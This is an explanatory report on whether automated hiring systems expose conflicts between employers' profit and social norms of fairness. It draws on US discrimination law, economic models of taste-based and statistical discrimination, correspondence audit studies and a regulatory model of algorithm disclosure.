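# Whether automated hiring decisions expose conflicts between firms and society

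## The claim and the ideas it depends on

Automated hiring is the use of software to score, rank or reject job applicants, often before any person has read their applications. This software, called a screening system, may be a statistical model trained on records of past workers, or a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that reads résumés according to written instructions. Much of the research on screening systems is about whether they discriminate. Some economists and lawyers have instead asked whether outsiders can examine a decision by software more easily than a decision by a manager, and whether automation therefore reveals conflicts between what profits an employer and what society thinks fair. Such a conflict, called a hidden conflict in this report, can last for decades if nobody can see how employers choose.

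Suppose a 35-year-old man applies for a warehouse job. He has the required experience and good references, and the only thing against him is a conviction for theft at age 20. The manager rejects him, explaining that other candidates were a better fit. That may be true, or the manager may have stopped reading at the conviction, out of distaste or because an employee with a record once stole from the stockroom. Neither the man nor the firm's owner can tell, and the manager may not know either. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, draw on a long line of psychological research to argue that people often cannot report why they chose as they did.

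Suppose the firm buys a screening system, and the man's score falls below the cut-off. He gets the same letter. But this time somebody had to choose a measurable outcome for the score to predict, such as whether a new worker stays for a year, and wrote that choice down. This outcome is the system's target. Somebody with access to the system can also delete the conviction from the application, run it again and see whether the man passes. This test is called a counterfactual query. If somebody asked the manager the same question, nobody could be confident in the answer.

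### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that machines reveal conflicts because a firm that automates its hiring exposes its aims. The more modest, conditional form is that machines can reveal conflicts if the firm keeps records of how it made the system and people outside the firm have access to both the records and the system.

Kleinberg and colleagues defend the conditional form of the claim. They want the law to make firms store every component of a screening system, including its training data, and open it to examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity*, which summarises their argument, describes a system's inputs and target as explicit, "though not always publicly visible".

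The strong form of the claim is hard to defend because nobody can tell what a trained model will do by reading its code. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that one has to run it. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Her warning counts heavily against the strong form but not against the conditional one. A tester who reruns the warehouse application without the conviction can learn whether the conviction changed the decision, even if no engineer can say why the model weighs it as it does. The test doesn't fully explain the decision, but it may be enough for a regulator or a court.

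The conditional form of the claim also has limits. Kleinberg and colleagues have in mind fixed systems that the firm has stored. If software constantly retrains itself on new data, as search engines do, the version that made a given decision may not survive. In many firms, a person can also override the score. Good records would show each override, but the reason for it would again be in that person's head.

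Several things have to go right between the purchase of a screening system and any change in how people with old convictions fare. The argument can fail at each of these links:

1. A stated goal. Someone has to write down what the employer wants, in terms definite enough to dispute.
2. A system that people can test, by feeding it altered applications and comparing the results.
3. A disparity traced to its cause. If one group does worse, someone has to work out whether the gap comes from the target, the inputs, the training or, as Kleinberg and colleagues stress, from disadvantages that arose before anyone applied.
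4. Access for outsiders such as rejected applicants, regulators, journalists and researchers.
5. Public attention. People have to hear of the conflict and mind about it.
6. A response by the firm, a court or a legislature, which may or may not leave applicants better off. Kleinberg and colleagues expect some good from the mere need to state a trade-off between values in numbers.

Software helps mostly with stating the goal and running the tests. Access depends on law and on what firms regard as trade secrets, and the public may not care.

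### What US law counts as discrimination

Most of this literature is about the United States, where the law has two concepts of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, whatever the employer's reason. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an employer who prefers working with men, one whose customers prefer men, and one who has convincing statistics that women leave the workforce sooner. All three break the rule if they favour men.

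Disparate impact means that a neutral practice falls harder on a protected group without sufficient job-related justification. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* that the company had required a high school diploma for promotion since 1955, a requirement that shut out most of its Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance, and it did not require proof of the company's intent.

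A common first check for disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If an employer selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The traditional US warning sign is a ratio below 0.8, which this employer would have avoided by selecting 40 applicants from the first group. The ratio does not account for qualifications, so a low ratio is a reason to ask the employer for a justification, but it does not show whether one exists.

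Disparate impact is usually the doctrine that matters for software. Jung and colleagues point out that designers rarely give their models race as an input, so anyone looking for disparate treatment will tend to find, correctly, that race had no direct effect. Racial groups may still fare very differently. Jung and colleagues add that systems based on generative AI might favour vague notions of "leadership" or "fit" that disadvantage some groups without mentioning a protected trait.

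The federal government is now abandoning this doctrine. In June 2026 the Justice Department told the EEOC that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. Under that opinion, an employer may use a practice generally related to job performance, such as a criminal-background check, if it is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling (National Law Review, *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact*, 2026). Private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). In October the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on conviction and arrest records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). For the warehouse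 applicant, this means that a test of the system may be technically easy, but the main federal agency has less and less reason to ask for one.

### When discrimination pays

Lawyers classify discrimination by what the employer did, while economists classify it by the employer's motive. The economists' categories show which cases involve a conflict between profit and social norms.

Taste-based discrimination is rejecting members of a group out of dislike, even when doing so reduces profit. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, a manager who dislikes a group hires one of its members only if that person is better than the rival candidate by enough to make up for the manager's discomfort. The manager therefore doesn't rank candidates by expected performance alone, and the firm ends up with worse workers. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, reports Kenneth Arrow's objection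 that employers without the prejudice would earn more, so competition should drive the others out. If the warehouse manager rejects former offenders only out of dislike, the interests of the firm's owner and society align, and the owner would want to know about the prejudice.

Statistical discrimination is judging individuals by real or supposed averages of their group because this seems to pay. Edmund Phelps gave the standard model in 1972. An employer wants to know an applicant's productivity but sees only a noisy signal of it, such as a test score, together with the applicant's group. The best estimate mixes the two:

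estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w equals σ² / (σ² + σₑ²), where σ² is the variance of productivity within the group and σₑ² is the variance of the noise in the signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that w is one half and that average productivity is 60 for workers without a record and 50 for workers with one. If two applicants both score 70 on the test, the employer estimates the productivity of the one without a record at 65 and the one with a record at 60. A firm that hires at 62 and above would hire the first and reject the second solely because of the record.

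The employer in this example bears nobody ill will, and if the averages are right, the policy makes money, so a rule against it would cost the firm money. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise say that an unbiased employer has to give up profit for a broader social goal when the law on protected traits bars it from acting on accurate statistics. This is a real conflict between the firm and society. Customers' prejudice creates another, since an employer who defers to it may earn more.

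If the firm has the average wrong, and workers with records in fact average 60, it is turning away good workers without gaining from it, and correcting the belief would benefit both sides. More information about each applicant also helps. With a perfect signal, the noise term is zero, w is 1 and the group average drops out of the formula. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) notes that statistical discrimination may shrink or vanish as information improves.

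However, the distinction between discrimination out of dislike, which costs firms money, and discrimination based on group averages, which makes them money, is not always clear. Onuchic describes models in which workers must search for jobs, and prejudice at some firms makes a long search less rewarding for the group it targets. Members of that group therefore settle for lower wages, and unprejudiced firms profit by paying them less. In other models, employers' belief that a group is less skilled on average is accurate only because they hold it. Workers who expect employers to doubt their skills have less reason to acquire them, so fewer do, although firms and workers would both be better off if everyone expected more. A single firm that acts on this belief may be maximising its own profit while helping to keep the group's average skill low.

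### How a firm gets a screening system

For the older, trained kind of system, Kleinberg and colleagues insist on distinguishing the trainer from the screener. The trainer is the procedure that learns from past data. It produces the screener, a scoring rule that takes one applicant's details and returns a prediction.

The designers start with a table of people the firm has hired before, one row for each. They pick one column as the target, for instance whether the person stayed a year. They then decide which other columns, such as experience, education or criminal convictions, the training procedure may use as predictors. The procedure calculates how much weight each predictor should get. If left-handed workers stayed as long as right-handed ones, it will give handedness no weight. Finally, the designers test the resulting scoring rule on past workers whose data wasn't used in training, because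 a rule can fit the quirks of one table and fail on everybody else.

People make the choices at the start, and the scoring rule follows more or less mechanically from those choices and the data. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore direct scrutiny at the target, the predictors and the training data rather than at the code. Two aspects of the process can mislead an inspector. First, leaving race out of the table does not guarantee that it stays out of the scores, because a permitted predictor such as a postcode may act as a proxy, carrying the same information. Second, the table contains outcomes only for people the firm hired. A warehouse that has never employed anyone with a conviction has no data on how long such people stay. If its system marks them down for the conviction itself, somebody must have added that rule by hand or brought in data from elsewhere.

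### Language models with written instructions

An employer that uses a language model usually doesn't train it. The company that made the model has already trained it on a vast amount of general text, and the employer supplies a job description, a résumé and some instructions. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares a model trained on hiring data to match candidates to jobs with general language models that received only the résumé, the job description and a prompt. Some systems fall between these two kinds. The one in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) first shows the language model a few sample résumés as a guide to judging the rest.

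Instructions to a hiring model can leave out what the firm wants from a hire. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether a candidate should get a phone screen. They gave each model the firm, job title, place, date and candidate's profile. The instructions named no target, such as sales or length of stay, so each model had to rely on whatever notion of a good candidate it had acquired in training. Those notions differed between models. Under identical wording, the oldest model, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, while several later ones favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.01 points.

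An employer can write far more than this. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) describe a system in which the firm specifies the qualifications it seeks, the rules for who goes forward, and who may grant exceptions. The firm also has to choose the form of the answer, which affects the result. In their experiment with 210 résumés and four models, numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail did, and when a model compared two résumés, their order could change which one it chose. The models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions. A written explanation from such a system is therefore weak evidence of how it decided, much as the manager's was.

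An outsider can still experiment. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses a method that labour economists apply to human recruiters. It looks at how a model scores freelancers and infers which features of a profile the model emphasises or overlooks. The same approach would work for the warehouse job. If the instruction asks only for "reliable" candidates, it doesn't specify how much a fifteen-year-old theft conviction should count, and the employer may never have thought about it. Running the man's application through the model with and without the conviction, enough times to rule out chance, would show how the conviction affects the result.

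## What can be learned about human hiring decisions

The case for screening systems is based on comparing them with managers, so its strength depends on how much anyone could find out about managers' hiring decisions. The obvious way to find out is to ask the managers.

### Asking the manager

A manager who rejected someone because of race has a good reason to lie about it, because federal law has forbidden such discrimination since 1964. Even an honest answer may not reveal much. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a manager who chose applicants who seemed like "good workers", which could mean almost anything.

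A manager may also give a sincere and specific answer that is wrong. In a classic study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position as a reason. When asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had mattered.

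Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that is closer to hiring. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant, then said how each detail had influenced their ratings. Their accounts had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects on ratings of her intelligence, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she would be with clients and 0.11 for how flexible she would be with them.

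Other participants, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect a person's ratings. Their guesses closely resembled the readers' accounts and were right and wrong about the same ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, rather than by observing the causes directly. Such explanations tend to be accurate when a well-known rule governs the choice. On this view, the warehouse manager could reliably report rejecting someone for lacking a forklift licence, but his account of why another applicant seemed "unreliable" would be weak evidence of the actual cause.

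This evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics soon disputed the statistics in the job-applicant experiment. A philosophy article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection. Even if that is right, it is little help to a court, which needs to know whether the applicant's race caused the rejection.

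*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence that people know their own reasons. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each with nine listed attributes, and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices and compared them with the stated weights. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy. Individual participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

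These results weaken the claim that managers do not know why they choose as they do. But the participants chose from tidy lists after the researchers told them to pay attention to how they chose, and they had nothing to hide. A manager interviewing a stranger is in a very different position. Even if he knows his reasons perfectly, he can keep them to himself, and nobody else can check what he says.

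### Sending out matched applications

Researchers can instead look at whom employers choose. Comparing real Black and white applicants is mostly inconclusive, because employers see things about them that researchers do not. Some researchers therefore sent pairs of trained testers to apply for the same jobs. But no two people are identical, and the testers knew the purpose of the experiment, which may have affected how they behaved. In a correspondence study, researchers avoid both problems by sending employers fictitious written applications that differ in only one trait, then comparing the replies.

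The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from job websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker ones. To protect the résumés' owners, they used Boston résumés as templates for Chicago and Chicago résumés as templates for Boston. They chose distinctively Black and white names from Massachusetts birth records, and checked with people in public places in Chicago that the names suggested the intended race.

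Between July 2001 and May 2002, researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They usually sent four résumés to each, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one from each pair to carry a Black-sounding name. They then recorded which résumés led employers to phone or email. Because chance decided which résumé got which name, any systematic difference in replies had to come from the names.

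The researchers sent 4,870 résumés. Those with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, and the smaller increase could easily be due to chance.

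Researchers have since varied many other traits in this way, including criminal records, and have used the same design to test language models.

### From the labour market to named firms

Bertrand and Mullainathan measured discrimination across two cities, but they sent only four résumés per advertisement, which reveals very little about any one employer. To measure discrimination at individual companies, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per job. With up to 1,000 applications to each company, the quirks of individual managers and branches would largely average out.

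Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names. This gap of about two percentage points is only a little smaller than the 3.2 points in the earlier study. The relative gap is far smaller. Applicants with white-sounding names were 9% more likely to be contacted, compared with 50% in the earlier study, partly because employers in the newer study replied to many more applicants.

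The racial gap varied greatly between firms. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, with no more than about one expected to be a false positive. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, but a labour-market average would not have shown this because the differences nearly cancelled out.

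These decisions were not purely human, since the applications went through the companies' hiring websites. However, the gaps were similar across the outside vendors that ran those websites, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between firms.

The same economists then turned the results into grades. A simple league table would have been misleading, because even 1,000 applications give only a rough estimate for one firm. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, treat each comparison of two firms as a bet. Ranking the pair correctly earns λ points, ranking it wrongly costs 1 point, and calling it a tie scores 0. If p is the probability that firm A discriminates more than firm B, ranking A as worse is a good bet only when

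λp − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1 / (1 + λ)

The economists set λ at one quarter, which weights a wrong ranking four times as heavily as a correct one, so they rank one firm above another only if they are at least 80% sure of the order. They applied this rule to 97 firms, keeping all the comparisons consistent with one another, and got three grades. The average gap in contact rates was 24% at the two firms with the worst grade and 3% at those with the best. When they also took each firm's industry into account, there were four grades, and five firms received the worst.

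The 2023 version withheld the companies' names, but Kline and colleagues published them in 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the car retailer AutoNation was among the worst performers and that Kroger and Avis-Budget were among the best. AutoNation did not reply to a request for comment. Genuine Parts, which owns Napa Auto Parts, said it was always evaluating its practices. The three grades mislead less than 4% of the time on average, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's research summary, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024).

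### What the experiments leave out

Even a reliable grade for a firm does not explain why it rejected a particular person. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, employers favoured the white-sounding names for 111 advertisements and the Black-sounding names for 46. Some of these employers may have discriminated, while others may have preferred a particular résumé or stopped reading after the first good one. The imbalance is strong evidence of discrimination overall, but it does not show which of the 111 employers discriminated. Similarly, the larger experiment by Kline and colleagues can show only that at least 20% of the jobs at the 23 firms they identified involved discrimination against Black names. The true share may be much higher, but a rejected applicant could not know whether the firm had discriminated in filling the job she applied for.

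Correspondence studies also usually stop at the callback, because a fictitious applicant cannot attend an interview. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) cites a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which went as far as a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. The paper also notes that researchers cannot easily test hiring through personal contacts. A firm might therefore treat written applications fairly and still discriminate in interviews, or hire mostly friends of its current staff.

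The experiments do not show whether employers act out of dislike, which costs the firm money, or on accurate group averages, which may earn it money, because both could produce the same callback rates. This is the most serious gap for the question of hidden conflicts.

The evidence on why employers discriminate is mixed. If employers simply lacked information about Black applicants, better credentials should have reassured them, but in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment they hardly did. The racial gap was also much the same across occupations and industries, and Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that existing economic theories explained their full results poorly. Kline and colleagues found smaller gaps at more profitable firms, as one would expect if prejudice costs money. They also found larger gaps in sectors where jobs involve more contact with people, which fits the idea that firms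 are deferring to prejudiced customers, and doing so may well be profitable. These are only correlations, and profitable firms differ from others in many ways.

### Proving a motive in court

Suppose that the warehouse applicant with the old theft conviction is Black, and he suspects that the manager would have overlooked the same conviction in a white man. That would be disparate treatment. Without a confession or an incriminating email, he has to prove it indirectly. The standard method comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973. It has three steps:

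1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a protected group, that he applied and was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with similar qualifications.
2. The employer has to give a legitimate reason for the rejection. It must produce some evidence, but it does not have to prove that this was its real reason.
3. The applicant then has to show that the stated reason is a pretext for discrimination.

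The warehouse applicant can probably manage the first step, and the firm can easily manage the second by pointing to the conviction. The third step is much harder for the applicant. In the original case, the company had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, and refused to rehire him, citing his part in illegal protests against it. The Court said that evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparable would be especially relevant. The warehouse applicant likewise needs to find a white man with a similar record whom the manager hired.

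There may be no comparable applicant. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that has hired ten people for a job in five years, with 20 qualifications that might matter. Hardly any two applicants will match on all 20, so the firm can nearly always point to some difference between them. If the manager says that the white applicant seemed more remorseful, the court has to decide whether to believe him.

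Statistics can be of limited help in proving discrimination in court. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a 1987 case in which a Black defendant challenged his death sentence with evidence of racial disparities across Georgia. The Supreme Court required proof of discrimination in his own case. Statistics carry more weight in employment cases about a firm's general practice, and Kline and colleagues note that a large disparity can sometimes be enough to establish an initial case of intentional discrimination. But they are unsure whether a correspondence study alone could win a disparate-treatment case, and see it mainly as a way to decide which firms to investigate. The EEOC can bring a charge of race or sex discrimination without a complaint from a victim, but it averaged only 13 such charges a year between 2016 and 2019.

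### Whether human discrimination was ever hidden

Some hiring discrimination was obvious long before firms automated hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers openly stated racial preferences in job advertisements. The economist Kenneth Arrow called discrimination in that period "a fact too evident for detection". Many people still admit to discriminatory views. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a national survey in which 28% of white respondents said it was acceptable to discriminate when selling a home.

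This objection is right about the total amount of discrimination. Researchers could measure that without screening systems, and Kline and colleagues went further by naming companies. But the reasons for discrimination and the individual cases mostly stayed hidden. A rejected applicant needs to know these, and so does anyone trying to tell whether the firm's interest conflicts with society's.

Grading individual firms also works only for very large employers. Kline and colleagues needed companies that advertised entry-level jobs across the country, and they still had to allow for a lot of statistical noise. A warehouse that fills two jobs a year advertises too few vacancies for such a test. Even if its manager threw away every application that mentioned a conviction, a researcher could send matched applications for a decade without being able to rule out chance.

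## Writing down what the employer wants

A manager can look for "good workers" without ever defining one, but the designers of a trained screening system have to choose a specific outcome for it to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department in which some officers are good at making arrests and others at developing rapport with the community. If the designers choose arrests as the target, the department will gradually fill with officers who are good at making them. If the department wants both, someone has to decide how much rapport is worth one arrest.

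### How the target changes who gets the job

Suppose a shop has one sales job and four applicants, and a screening system makes these (invented) predictions about them:

| Applicant | First-year sales | Months in the job | Manager's rating (out of 5) | Sales over the whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $286,000 | 11 | 3.6 | $286,000 |
| Omar | $276,000 | 14 | 4.5 | $322,000 |
| Joan | $240,000 | 30 | 3.9 | $600,000 |
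| Pete | $216,000 | 32 | 3.4 | $576,000 |

If the target is first-year sales, Ruth gets the job. If it is length of stay, Pete gets it, although he sells the least per month. Omar ranks first on managers' ratings. Joan ranks first on sales over the whole stay, and Ruth ranks last. The shop could defend any of the four as its best applicant, and the system cannot determine which of them is.

The choice of target can also affect whole groups. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a data-entry firm that measures output by hours at work rather than by the amount of data entered, because an unused computer is a wasted resource. Women may work fewer hours because of differences in home life, so this target could disadvantage them even if they enter as much data. A designer might choose it in order to hire fewer women, or might choose it innocently, without having thought about its effect on them.

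A system trained to predict managers' ratings also learns any prejudice in them. Kleinberg and colleagues think that training on human judgments may be the most important way designers introduce disparate impact by accident. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) identifies another drawback, using a mathematical model in which a system selects equally from each group and managers then assess the people it selected. In this model, a system trained on managers' scores mostly repeats their opinion. One that predicts performance equally well but matches their assessments less closely adds new information, which leads to better and more diverse hires.

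Employers often have little choice of target. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a survey of companies that sell screening systems, found that vendors generally let clients decide what to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. But many companies don't keep comprehensive records of employee performance, so the designer may have to use whatever data exists. The target then reflects the firm's record-keeping more than what the firm wants.

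Some firms could define a good employee more deliberately. *FairTargetSim* (2024) presents an interactive simulator that shows how the definition changes the evaluation of individual applicants and groups. The paper suggests that employers ask several managers whom they consider good, or combine measures such as sales, length of stay and years to promotion. Each way of weighting these measures gives a different definition, and the employer can compare the results before choosing one.

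Such comparisons can also clarify what people are arguing about. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, argue that disputes about bias often hide disputes about objectives, and that algorithms make the objectives and the trade-offs within them more explicit. Someone who calls the shop's rejection of Pete biased may really believe that the shop should value loyalty more than quick sales.

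### A planner and a firm

Once the firm has a target, it is possible to state exactly how its interests differ from society's. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, do this by imagining a social planner, an authority that makes the selection on society's behalf. The planner chooses a selection rule that maximises

the sum, over all g and w, of ψ_g × θ(g,w) × t(g,w) × P(g,w)

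subject to a limit on places:

the sum, over all g and w, of t(g,w) × P(g,w) ≤ C

The symbols have the following meanings:

- g is the applicant's group, either the disadvantaged group or everyone else.
- w is the applicant's other recorded characteristics, such as qualifications and experience. (It is not the weight w in Phelps's formula.)
- P(g,w) is the share of all applicants who belong to group g and have characteristics w.
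- θ(g,w) is the average outcome for such people, for instance how much they would produce if hired.
- t(g,w) is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the rule selects them.
- ψ_g is the weight that the planner gives to outcomes in group g. A higher weight for the disadvantaged group expresses a preference for equity.
- C is the share of applicants for whom there are places.

A private firm solves the same problem with its own weights, λ_g, in place of ψ_g. If it cares only about output, it weights the two groups equally.

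Suppose six people apply for three jobs. The predicted outputs are 100, 96 and 92 in group A, and 95, 90 and 85 in group B, the disadvantaged group. In the model's notation, each P(g,w) is one sixth and C is one half. A firm that cares only about output hires the applicants predicted to produce 100, 96 and 95, for a total of 291.

Now suppose the planner gives group B a weight of 1.1 and group A a weight of 1. The applicants in group B count as 104.5, 99 and 93.5, so the planner takes the applicants at 100, 95 and 90. The applicant at 90 replaces the one at 96, which lowers total output from 291 to 285, or by about 2%.

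Any weight between about 1.067 and 1.176 leads to the same three hires as a weight of 1.1. Above the lower value, 90 times the weight exceeds 96, so the third place goes to group B. The choice changes again only above the upper value, where 85 times the weight exceeds 100. Planners who disagree about how much extra weight group B deserves would therefore make the same hires if their weights fall within this range.

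This is the simplest form of conflict between the firm and society, and here the trade-off can be measured. Nobody could have measured it if a manager had chosen the three people after six interviews. Kleinberg and colleagues say such trade-offs have been hard or almost impossible to see in human decisions because so little could be quantified.

The planner's solution, which amounts to a lower cut-off for group B, may be illegal for a real employer. If the groups are racial, a US employer with separate cut-offs would be treating applicants differently by race. Kleinberg and colleagues note that race-conscious policies aimed at fair representation raise serious legal problems. If group B were instead people with old convictions, such as the warehouse applicant, a lower cut-off would not in itself be disparate treatment, because a criminal record is not a protected trait under federal employment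 law.

### Why a concern for equity need not change the training

In much of the computer science literature, researchers choose a definition of fairness and then look for the most accurate predictor that satisfies it. Rambachan and colleagues conclude instead that a planner who makes the selection herself would train the predictor the same way however much she cared about equity, a result they call equity irrelevance. She would give it every available characteristic, including group membership, and express her preference for equity only through the cut-offs.

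In the example of the six applicants, the planner and the firm need the same predictions and differ only in how they use them. Suppose somebody removes a characteristic from the data in the name of fairness, and the system can no longer distinguish the two weaker applicants in group B. Both now have a predicted output of 87.5. With the weight of 1.1, that becomes 96.25, which still just beats the group A applicant's 96, so the planner gives one of them the third place. Group B gains no extra places, and because she has to choose between the two at random, half the time the place goes to the one who would produce 85 instead of the one who would produce 90.

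The result holds even if the data is biased. Suppose managers rate women 5 points too low. A planner who knows this can predict the ratings as accurately as possible and then add 5 points to the women's predictions. In the model, she ignores the data only if she believes it contains no information about the outcome she cares about. The model also requires her to have some belief about the size of the managers' bias, but in practice she may have no idea how large it is.

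Vendors have tended to discard information that this result implies they should keep. The survey in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* describes how two of them, HireVue and pymetrics, tested their models for disparities and then removed or reduced the influence of features closely correlated with a protected trait. They reported that this could greatly reduce disparities with little loss of accuracy. If that is right, their models had little need of the discarded information. Vendors may also be unable to use the planner's method, which depends on setting different cut-offs for different groups. If their clients cannot lawfully do that, they have to reduce the gap another way.

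### What full disclosure achieves

Rambachan and colleagues then consider a planner who can only regulate firms, some of which are prejudiced. In the model, a prejudiced firm gives the disadvantaged group's output a lower weight, which is Becker's taste-based discrimination. If the firm values output from group B at 90%, the group B applicant at 95 counts as 85.5, and the firm takes the applicants at 100, 96 and 92. Its output is 288, 3 less than if it had hired the applicant at 95.

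Banning the use of group membership is an obvious remedy, but the firm can respond by using other characteristics as proxies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that workers with a forklift licence produce 100 and those without produce 90, whatever their group. The disadvantaged group makes up 20% of applicants with a licence and 50% of those without. The firm values the group's output at 80% of its actual value. If the firm can use only the licence, it values the average applicant with a licence at 96 and the average applicant without one at 81, so it ranks them as an unprejudiced firm would.

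Now the firm can also use postcodes, which do not affect output. In one district, 90% of licence holders belong to the disadvantaged group, so the firm values a licence holder there at 82. In another district, 10% of applicants without a licence belong to the group, so the firm values them at 88.2. The firm now prefers these applicants to the more productive licence holders from the first district.

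A regulator doesn't know what predicts output in every industry, so she can't be sure that postcodes are useless and should be banned. An honest firm might have found that people who live nearby are absent less often. Allowing more characteristics helps honest firms make better predictions but also gives prejudiced firms more ways to exclude people. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility tradeoff. They show that, under their assumptions, some discrimination always survives when people make the decisions, because the regulator has to set one rule for firms with different beliefs about what matters.

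Full disclosure removes the dilemma. If firms must hand over the training data, the training procedure and the selection rule, the regulator can find out for herself which characteristics predict output. She then lets each firm use exactly those characteristics and bans the use of group membership. As in the example with the licence alone, the prejudiced firm gets the same ranking as the honest one, and discrimination falls to zero.

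In the model, disclosing only the selection rule achieves nothing. The regulator can see that a firm uses postcodes but not why, so she is in the same position as when people made the decisions. This supports the claim that automated hiring exposes conflicts between firms and society only if firms disclose more than the rule. Whether they disclose that much in practice is a separate question.

The result also depends on generous assumptions. The permitted characteristics must not reveal an applicant's group with certainty, or the firm could discriminate as precisely as before. The training data must be a random sample of the population, but real firms have outcomes only for people they hired. The model also leaves out errors from small samples.

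More importantly, "zero discrimination" here means only that prejudiced firms choose as unprejudiced firms would. In this part of the model, the planner gives both groups equal weight, so she wants the same choices as an unprejudiced firm. Applied loosely to the six applicants, disclosure would raise the prejudiced firm's output from 288 to 291, which should please its owner. It would not move any firm to the output of 285 that a planner with a weight of 1.1 prefers. The theorem therefore does not resolve the conflict that arises when fairness costs firms money, because it concerns discrimination that lowers their profits.

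### When the firm and society want different outcomes

Both results assume that the firm and society agree on which outcome matters, even if they weigh it differently for different groups. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail, and ask whether there is "a common definition of a 'good employee'".

Their main example is an algorithm that hospitals used to direct the sickest patients to extra care. It produced large racial disparities because it predicted the cost of treating patients rather than their health. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a shorter paper by the same economists, offers two interpretations. The designers may have wanted to predict health and used cost because it was convenient. Or cost may have been the right target for profit-maximising hospitals and insurers but the wrong one for society.

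If the target was a careless substitute, a better measure of health would serve everybody. If it was what the hospitals wanted, they would have no reason to replace it unless somebody made them. The written target is the same in both cases, so it does not show whether there is a conflict of interest. One way to find out is to show the firm a better measure and see whether it switches.

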